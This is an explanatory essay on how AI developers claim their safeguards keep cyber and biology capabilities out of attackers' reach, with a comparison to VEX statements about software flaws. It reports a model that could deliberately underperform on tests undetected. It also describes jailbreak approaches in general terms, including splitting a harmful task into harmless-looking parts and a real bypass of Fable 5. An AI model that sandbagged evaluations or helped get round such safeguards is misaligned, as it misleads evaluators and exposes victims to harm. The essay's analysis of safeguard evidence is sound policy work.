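# Claims that safeguards keep an AI model's dangerous capabilities out of reach: evidence, correction and liability

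## Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the claims made about them

Some AI models can help a person cause severe harm, for example by finding ways into computer systems or guiding work on biological weapons. Developers release many of these models to the public with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep the harmful abilities out of attackers' reach, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, limiting who may use it or banning people who misuse it. Developers state that their safeguards achieve this, and such a statement is called a safeguard claim.

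On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Those organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a program Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government. Both products use the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company's announcement, describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 "with cyber safeguards lifted".

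The difference in use comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that detect harmful requests or outputs and block the response. When a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry sets off a classifier, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens when the classifiers detect distillation, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). More than 95% of early sessions never triggered the switch, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

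In April Anthropic withheld an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic described Fable 5, which it released in June, as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger. It made the model public because it now judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". That judgment came into question within weeks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), brought them back on July 1 with a new classifier.

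### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help someone cause severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers the policies most often covered were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

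Developers have to test for these abilities because they cannot predict them from a training plan. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapy. The model did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task. The company warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Abilities like this are dual use, and a developer can seldom remove the harmful uses while keeping the beneficial ones.

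Test results also determine what a developer must do next. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A threshold therefore concerns what a model could do without safeguards, whereas safeguard claims are about whether an outsider can get at that ability.

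Most thresholds rest on some notion of uplift, meaning how much more a model helps an attacker than other tools would. Developers disagree about what to compare the model with. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic with other sources such as search engines. A model's uplift over current tools shrinks as soon as an equally able model is available elsewhere, even though its own capabilities haven't changed, whereas its uplift over the tools of 2021 stays the same.

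Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic had teams work on research scenarios with its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, and asked graders how long the same work would take without the model. The graders estimated 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work that teams had done with another Claude model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second of the company's biology thresholds, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have crossed it.

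A test can also miss an ability the model has. Elicitation means getting a model to show such an ability, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A model that refuses every question on a virology exam scores zero but may still know the answers, so evaluators ask for versions without safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received several such versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put the model's score on a virology test at about 61%, with the biological classifiers off and refused questions excluded. The expert baseline is 21.6%. Another task measured whether the model could get around the screening that protects DNA synthesis services from misuse. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while all the versions with the safeguards that ordinary users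 meet refused every request. Since these are versions of one model, the refusals measure access to the capability rather than whether the model has it.

Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since someone else may elicit more. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and CVEs

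A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner never intended. Heartbleed, a famous example, was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The code did not check whether an incoming message was as long as the sender declared, so anyone who could connect to an affected server could read pieces of its memory, which sometimes contained passwords and encryption keys.

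An exploit is a program or a series of inputs that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one is often harder than finding the vulnerability, because modern systems have further defenses behind the first flaw. OpenAI's ratings reflect this difference. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help. OpenAI rated it High. OpenAI later explained that a model is Critical if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or plan and execute a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model rated Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies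 as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The identifier lets software makers, customers and security researchers confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. It does not indicate whether the flaw can do damage in a particular product that contains the faulty code. Makers can address that in a separate machine-readable statement called a VEX.

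### The layers of safeguards

A request to a model that runs on its developer's servers goes through several safeguards, and the first ones apply to the account. Anyone may use Fable, but organizations must apply for Mythos through verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Access can also vary by subject. In June Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

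The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to recognize and refuse harmful requests. Its refusals can weaken from one version to the next without users noticing. With the biological classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA screening task, where earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards still refused every request because the classifiers caught the requests the model let through. SecureBio found the gap only because it could switch the classifiers off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request without the classifiers.

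Classifiers can check a request as it arrives. OpenAI has also added classifiers that monitor a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes, and can stop an unsafe answer partway. Further scans check certain conversations and block unsafe outputs. These safeguards also block harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI lets users easily retry blocked requests on a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic accepted an even less precise filter for Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

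The last layer works after the model has answered. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the developer can close the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose, including traffic from business customers. Such review cannot undo an answer already given, but it can stop an attacker from getting more. That matters because, as OpenAI argues, severe harm requires a series of successful steps, and blocking any one of them may prevent it. Most of these layers exist only on the developer's servers, so they do not protect an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

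### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and system cards

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly in its documents, for prompts that defeat the model's trained refusals. The jailbreak scores in its GPT-6 Astra card come from tests without the classifiers and other production safeguards, so they measure only the trained refusals and are not directly comparable to another company's figures for a complete system.

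Many jailbreaks yield a single bad answer, but a universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model across a whole class of harmful tasks as if it had no safeguards. Developers fear this kind most. Anthropic wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". Its stated aim is to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

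Developers try to find jailbreaks before others do through red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs attack the system and report what worked. Anthropic tested Fable 5 using its own staff, a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI also automates red-teaming, and used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models.

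The results go into a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. It is the fullest public account of the evidence for a safeguard claim, and the company that sells the model writes it. Developers also revise their cards. Two days after the June launch, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because several figures had the name Mythos instead of Fable. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to replace health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

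### The newest models

Anthropic has kept the June design through two upgrades. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that having cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable "allows us to make it available to all users".

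OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. In system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. In July, its best public model was still rated High. Before Astra's release in September, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities.

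When models could do little harm, a wrong claim about safeguards did little damage. Now anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards effectively has Mythos without applying for it. The hospitals, software makers and governments that would bear the damage had no part in judging whether the safeguards were good enough. They have the developer's statement and whatever evidence it chooses to publish. What must a developer show before anyone may rely on such a statement? If the statement turns out to be false, what should the consequences be, and for whom?

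## What "cannot be reached" can mean

A developer who tells the public that attackers cannot reach a dangerous capability may be making any of four claims. The first is absence, meaning that the model lacks the ability. The second is removal, meaning that the developer removed the ability or kept the model from ever learning it. The third is blocking, meaning that the model has the ability but the system around it blocks access. The fourth is difficulty, meaning that attackers can reach the ability, but so slowly, at such expense or with such a risk of detection that the developer considers the remaining danger acceptable.

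People often confuse absence claims with blocking claims. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) amounts to an absence claim about Fable 5. The story reports that Anthropic would block the model from cybersecurity tasks, which is a blocking claim. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the story's claim was right.

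### What would refute each claim

An absence claim is false if anyone can get the model to complete the task by any means, including switching off the classifiers, supplying better tools or training the model further. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not finish an attack on a well-defended target without help. If a better-equipped team got the same model to finish one, that would show the model had the ability, even if the team never broke a safeguard. A low score is even weaker evidence of absence if the model can deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to.

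Removal claims are about training. OpenAI filters GPT-5.6's training data with classifiers that help "prevent or reduce" harmful content. It doesn't claim that this removed the model's skills in cybersecurity or biology, and it rates both High. To refute a removal claim, someone has to restore the ability with much less effort than it would take to teach it to a model that never had it. Mythos 5's success in the viral shell test suggests that a model may also work out what its developer left out of training.

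A developer who makes a blocking claim accepts that the model has the ability, so capability tests can't refute the claim. A jailbreak can refute it, and so can a stolen password to an account with fewer safeguards or a software bug that lets requests skip the classifiers. Taken literally, the claim is false once one user completes one task that the developer said the system would block.

A cost claim can still be true after a single success of that kind. To refute it, a critic has to show that the kind of attacker the developer had in mind could succeed within the assumed time and budget, before the developer noticed. If a criminal found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon and used it against a thousand companies before losing the account, that would refute a claim that jailbreaks are slow and expensive. The claim would stand if a state laboratory needed six months to find the same jailbreak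 and the developer closed it within a day. Nobody can test a cost claim if the developer never states its assumptions about time and money.

### A general form

A single inequality can express what all four claims are supposed to secure:

P(A completes T within t, with v) − P(A completes T within t, without v) ≤ e

Here P stands for probability, and the other terms mean the following:

- v is the exact version of the whole deployed system, including the model, its classifiers, the rules for accounts and the monitoring.
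- A is a class of attackers, defined by their skill, their money and the access they have.
- T is a set of complete harmful tasks, such as building a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a current browser.
- t is the period in which the attackers may try.
- "Without v" means the same attackers using everything else available in that period, including other AI models. This is the baseline.
- e is the largest increase in their chance of success that the developer accepts.

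Suppose a small criminal group with ordinary accounts and $50,000 has a 2% chance of completing a certain task within six months. With the system, its chance is 5%, an increase of three percentage points, so the claim is true if e is 0.05 and false if e is 0.01. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how many groups try and how much damage each success does. If 200 such groups try, there will be six more successful attacks on average. The inequality should also hold for each task in T separately, because an average over many tasks could hide a large increase on the most dangerous one.

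*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives similar advice to people who write rules for AI systems. When a rule defines forbidden output by its meaning or effect, the paper recommends against requiring that a system never produce it. The rule should instead specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary to which that rate applies.

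A claim that a capability "cannot be reached" has to account for an adversary, because errors in ordinary use are a poor guide to errors under attack. Let α be the chance that a given use comes from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden answer past the safeguard, and λ the least damage such an answer does. The expected damage per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the safeguard fails on average. A classifier might miss one harmful request in 100,000 in everyday traffic and still miss most of those from an attacker who has learned which kinds of request it fails to catch.

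Developers seldom state all the terms, and the meaning of a claim changes with each one they leave out.

Without v, the claim appears to cover every system sold under the same name. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier it lacked in June, so a test of the June system is only indirect evidence about the July one. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback.

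If a developer doesn't specify whom its safeguards stop, readers may assume that the claim covers everyone from a novice to an intelligence service. The developer may have tested the safeguards only against people who ask plainly and give up when refused.

If a developer omits T, a word like "safe" seems to cover every kind of harm. Anthropic's published list for Fable 5 is much narrower. The company intends its cybersecurity classifiers to block ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and the writing of exploits, among other things. They are not meant to cover fraud, scams without malware or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers may block some of these. If someone used Fable to defraud pensioners, that would not refute Anthropic's claim about cyberattacks, but it might give the victims reason to doubt that the model was safe.

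Without the time period t, a forecast that safeguards will hold for some months becomes a promise that they will hold indefinitely. Testing before release lasts weeks or months, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is public, and can share what they find.

If the developer leaves out the baseline, any harmful answer counts as a failure, even one found in textbooks. If the developer leaves out e, readers will probably assume that e is zero, meaning that the system never helps any attacker.

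### What developers have claimed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". The phrase identifies the system but specifies nothing else. Since the company aimed only to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive, the fairest reading is that it claimed getting past the safeguards would take time and money, without saying how much. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the safeguards as making the model "safer for general use", which is much easier to defend because any safeguard that works at all makes a model safer.

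The June announcement also contains a blocking claim. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its tests of cyberattack skills and wrote that the classifiers kept it from making "any progress". According to a caption, the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. In the terms of the inequality, T was the company's own set of tests and A was people who do not try to get around a refusal. The result is strong for those people but gives almost no information about attackers who do try, which Anthropic examined separately. Blocked requests also got no answer in these tests, whereas an ordinary user would get one from Opus 4.8.

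In the June 30 post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". This is a blocking claim because the company gives its safeguards as the reason, though a quick reader could take it for an absence claim. The word "unique" limits the claim to capabilities that other public models don't offer. A jailbreak that let a user find flaws no other public model could find would therefore refute it, but one that yielded only what those models offer would not.

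OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and it used nearly the same words about GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. These are cost claims. By rating GPT-6 Astra Critical, OpenAI in effect announces that the model has the ability, so its claim doesn't depend on the ability being absent. OpenAI writes "sufficiently" instead of giving a number for e. It can therefore describe almost any incident short of a catastrophe as consistent with its claim, and a critic can describe the same incident as a refutation.

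Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, from September, refers to safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This is a blocking claim, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn which tasks it covers. Developers also compare their safeguards with their own earlier ones. Anthropic called those on Fable 5 the strongest it had ever applied, and in November OpenAI described those on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in similar terms. Both statements could be true even if a determined attacker could get through the safeguards in a day.

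### Hard cases

An attacker can divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Every answer may then comply with the developer's rules while the attacker still completes the task. In that case a blocking claim about single requests would hold but the inequality would fail, so T has to consist of complete tasks. Amer and colleagues exclude these attacks from their analysis. A developer may catch some of them by monitoring across conversations, but that monitoring doesn't cover the parts an attacker sends to another developer's model.

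Another difficulty arises when a jailbreak yields an answer that a weaker public model would also have given. This happened in June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The researchers had got past a block, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing from those answers. The comparison covers only the flaws the researchers reported, so it can't show how much the same technique would have added on harder flaws that the other models would have missed.

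Thieves who copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it on their own machines without system v. A blocking claim about the hosted service would still be true, but it wouldn't protect anyone the thieves attacked. An absence claim would also hold for the stolen copy, as would a removal claim if restoring the ability were expensive enough. A developer that relies on blocking therefore has to say whether A includes people who might steal the weights, and what stops them. OpenAI reports stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for Astra and similar models.

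The baseline can also change while the system stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic also uses a moving baseline to decide what to block. It wants Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so it needs to block fewer tasks as those models improve.

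Comparing a model with a baseline that includes other public models is a reasonable way to measure what that model adds, but it can hide a danger that several models create together. If two public models would each, alone, raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 20%, withdrawing either would leave the chance at 20%. Each developer could truthfully state that its model adds nothing, although the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed as before. If one developer then fixes its safeguards, the other's claim becomes false even though its own product hasn't changed. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses for its biology threshold, avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure how much a new release adds to the existing danger. A claim should at least give the date of its baseline and list the models it includes.

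### The absolute version

If e is zero and A includes everyone, a blocking claim means that no attacker will ever get past the safeguards. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*), Vassilev (2026) argued that no developer can truthfully claim this, because no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

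Vassilev's (2025) proof, published as a preprint, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable from those rules. Vassilev treats guardrails as an algorithm that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. He initially assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because padding a forbidden prompt with harmless text produces a longer forbidden one.

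For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. A simple program could then search all prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first verified case and output that prompt. This program consists of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly requires a program longer than n. This contradiction shows that, for large n, the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

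A further theorem extends the argument to real models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It assumes that the guardrails have far fewer rules than there are possible harmful prompts, and that the system has every algorithm that outputs strings up to the length limit.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The checker in the proof fails to verify a fact about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that fact. The prompts in the proof also come from a set that Vassilev defines as the ones the policy blocks. A filter that refuses everything is a simple counterexample, because it is a finite set of rules and no prompt gets past it. Such a filter makes the model useless, so a sound version of the argument has to require that the filter let legitimate work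 through.

Amer and colleagues include that requirement. They define a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string, such a guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. An algorithm can check outputs for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it does something harmful when run, for the same reason that none can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A guard that catches all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar proof for guardrails placed between an AI agent and a computer, and adds that any finite blocklist misses some dangerous programs.

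Even this result does not fully cover real products, because their answers have a maximum length. The number of possible forbidden answers is therefore finite, and Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect guard then exists in principle, though it might be only an extremely long list. No general method can construct such guards from the length limit, and the theorem does not settle whether any particular guard would be practical to use. Amer and colleagues also found that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. A developer cannot monitor exploit code this way when a customer runs it elsewhere, so the developer has to judge the text before handing it over.

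Even if every useful system has some bypass, serious harm might still be out of practical reach. An attacker would have to find the bypass, get something from it that other tools don't offer, and carry out the rest of the attack before the developer blocked it. The theorems don't give the probability of any of these steps. Amer and colleagues state that theirs sets no minimum for a guard's average error, and the infinitely many mistakes it predicts could all involve text that nobody would ever write. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a bypass, but a skilled person might still find the next one within a day. Only evidence about actual attacks can show how hard the search is.

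NIST's announcement of the article overstates what the proof shows, but its practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Vassilev recommends constantly red-teaming, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an exploit occurs. He told the agency that the goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which is a cost claim with A defined by those resources.

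Developers have also given up the absolute claim that dangerous capabilities cannot be reached. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models and some that unlock a specific harmful behavior. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that OpenAI has made similar acknowledgments. It also treats the claim that jailbreaks are permanent as something NIST has proved. It is sensible to predict that jailbreaks will persist, but the long record of successful ones supports that prediction much better than NIST's theorem does.

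A developer that expects jailbreaks can't mean "prevent" literally. When it says its safeguards block a capability, it is claiming that they make the capability harder to reach, and it should give readers some idea of how much harder. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which no product is free of either, though it notes that people can find and patch software vulnerabilities more easily. Software makers accepted long ago that their products would always have flaws, and they have had decades to work out how to tell customers which ones matter.

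## How software makers state that a flaw is not exploitable

Most software products contain components that other people wrote, and those components often contain further ones. When someone publishes a flaw in a popular library, every maker that uses it has to find out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in its product. Customers want to know too. *Signal in the Noise* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), draws on interviews with large software makers. It says Microsoft reports that flaws in libraries such as curl lead to hundreds of unnecessary support tickets.

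Customers often learn of these flaws from a scanner, which looks up each component listed in a product's software bill of materials (SBOM) by name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. The scanner doesn't check whether the product ever runs the faulty code. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) checked a set of scanner alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mainly because the product never used the vulnerable code. They removed 61.9% of the false alerts by analyzing which functions the products call. Even if that analysis kept every true alert, about four in five of the remaining alerts would still be false.

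VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, lets a software maker investigate once whether a flaw is exploitable and publish the answer in a form that scanners can read. Docker, for example, ships VEX statements with its hardened images, which are packages of software that customers build on. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains that scanners can use these statements to suppress alerts that don't apply. A wrong statement may hide a real flaw from every customer who relies on it.

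### The fields of a VEX statement

The basic definitions are in *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA hosted the working group of companies and government experts who wrote the document, but it does not represent official agency policy. A VEX document contains one or more statements, each giving a single status for one vulnerability in one or more products.

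The table shows the main fields for an example from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) – Use Cases* (2022). A fictional maker, Example Company, sells a product called ABC, and version 4.2 includes Log4j, the logging library that had the Log4Shell flaw. The product, flaw, status and reason come from CISA, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | What it records | Example Company's entry |
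|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | A name that distinguishes this document from others | ExampleCompany/VEX-001 |
| Document version | A number that rises with every change | 1 |
| Author | The person or organization responsible for the content | Example Company |
| Time | When the author first issued the document and last updated it | December 14, 2021, for both |
| Product identifier | The product, usually by maker, name and version | Example Company/ABC/4.2 |
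| Vulnerability identifier | One flaw, usually by its CVE, with a description or a link to one | CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell) |
| Status | One of four values | Not affected |
| Justification | One of five standard reasons for "not affected" | Vulnerable code not present |
| Impact statement | An explanation in the author's own words | We removed the class with the vulnerable code before shipping. |

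The author field must name a person or an organization. If a tool generated the statement, the author can name the tool in a separate, optional field.

The four statuses are "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". "Not affected" means that customers need to do nothing about the flaw. The author should give one of the five standard justifications for this status, and otherwise must write an impact statement explaining why the product is safe. "Affected" requires a statement of what customers should do, such as installing an update. "Fixed" means that the listed versions contain a repair. "Under investigation" is temporary, and the author should replace it after learning more. There is no default status, so customers can't take the absence of a statement to mean that a product is safe.

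A statement covers only the versions and the flaw that it names. Within weeks of Log4Shell, three more Log4j vulnerabilities became public, and Example Company's statement covers none of them. CISA also warns against statements about "all versions". A maker might truthfully write that no version of its product has a certain Java flaw because the product is written in Rust, but that statement may become false if the maker later rewrites the product in Java and forgets the old statement. Red Hat's *Redefining security data* announced that its VEX files would list specific releases of its operating system, such as RHEL 9.6, instead of just "RHEL 9".

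### The five justifications

A maker who selects "component not present" states that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable library. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) – Status Justifications* (2022) gives the example of a product written in Python and Elixir, which can't have the Log4j flaw because it contains no Java code. The evidence is a complete list of what the maker shipped, but such lists can have gaps, partly because Java archives often contain other archives. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* cites a 2023 study in which six SBOM tools, run on 26 Java projects, could produce different component lists for the same project.

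"Vulnerable code not present" means that the product contains the library but not the faulty part of it. The compiler may have removed the faulty function, or the maker may ship an older version that predates the flaw. Build settings, version histories and the shipped files can serve as evidence. To use this evidence, the maker has to know exactly which functions are faulty. Zhou and colleagues found that the main vulnerability databases often lack that information in a form that tools can read.

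The third justification, "vulnerable code not in execute path", means that the product contains the faulty code but never runs it. For example, some applications used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers. They contained the Heartbleed flaw but never called the faulty code, so attackers couldn't exploit it there.

The usual evidence for this justification is reachability analysis. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions in the program call which others, and follows every call from the points where the program starts running. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool reports it as unreachable. If the graph is missing a call, the tool can wrongly report the functions beyond that call as unreachable.

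Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested verdicts that code is unreachable by running the programs. Their analysis, built on the tool Joern, marked 123 functions as unreachable in asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions, but 113 of them executed when the program ran. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable executed. Sublist3r creates objects from a list of search-engine classes, and the call graph lacked those calls because the code doesn't name the classes at that point. In asciinema, restoring four missing calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The analysis had also marked five possible security problems in asciinema as unreachable, and all five were in code that ran.

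These error rates are not typical, because in both programs Joern's call graph disagreed with one drawn by hand. The counts are minimums, since a function that didn't run in these tests might run in other circumstances. The method can fail this badly on a language like Python, which lets programs pass functions and classes around as data. Similar errors occur with third-party components. The paper cites an earlier study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which static analysis classed dependencies as unused although the system's own tests executed their vulnerable code in 11 cases.

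Even a correct call graph shows only the paths that the programmer created. CISA warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program onto another path. Conversely, reachable code isn't always exploitable, because an attack may also need a certain configuration or environment.

The last two justifications concern code that the product does run. "Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary" means that no attacker can influence the code in the way an exploit requires. "Inline mitigations already exist" means that an attacker may be able to influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack. CISA explains the difference with EternalBlue, a vulnerability in Windows file sharing. If a device has the file-sharing ports disabled and users can't enable them, the attacker has no control over the vulnerable code. If the ports are open but a built-in firewall blocks the network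 from reaching them, the firewall is an inline mitigation.

To support a claim that attackers can't control the code, the maker has to trace every route outside data could take to reach it. The claim also assumes that the attacker doesn't use a second vulnerability, although CISA notes that many attackers chain several together. To support a claim that a mitigation prevents exploitation, the maker has to test the protection against attacks and confirm that neither users nor attackers can switch it off. CISA's definition requires that the mitigation completely prevent exploitation "based on known attack vectors", so the statement could be correct when issued even if a new kind of attack later succeeds. The mitigation justification is the closest to an AI developer's blocking claim, since in both cases the danger is still present and a protection is meant to block it.

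The five justifications become harder to verify in this order, though CISA doesn't rank them. The first two are about files, which anyone with a copy of the product can inspect. The third is about every way the program might run, the fourth about every input an attacker might send, and the fifth about every attack on the protection. CISA says that the last two rely on expert analysis. Under CISA's advice, a maker whose supplier reports a component as unaffected generally has to assess its own product afresh, but it may be able to reuse the supplier's justification if it is one of the first two, which are also the easiest to verify.

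### What a customer can check

A customer of Example Company can test most of the company's statement without access to the source code. The customer first checks whether the installed version is 4.2 and, if the document has a digital signature, whether Example Company signed it. CISA recommends signatures but doesn't require them. The customer then opens the Log4j archive in the product's files and looks for the class that contained the flaw. Other components may include their own copies of Log4j, so the search has to cover archives nested inside other archives. An update or a new plug-in could put the class back, so the search is worth repeating after either one.

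If the customer finds the class, Example Company's justification is false. The product might still be unaffected, for example because it never runs the class, but the maker would have to show that separately. If the class is missing everywhere, the customer has good evidence for the statement without having to trust the maker's judgment.

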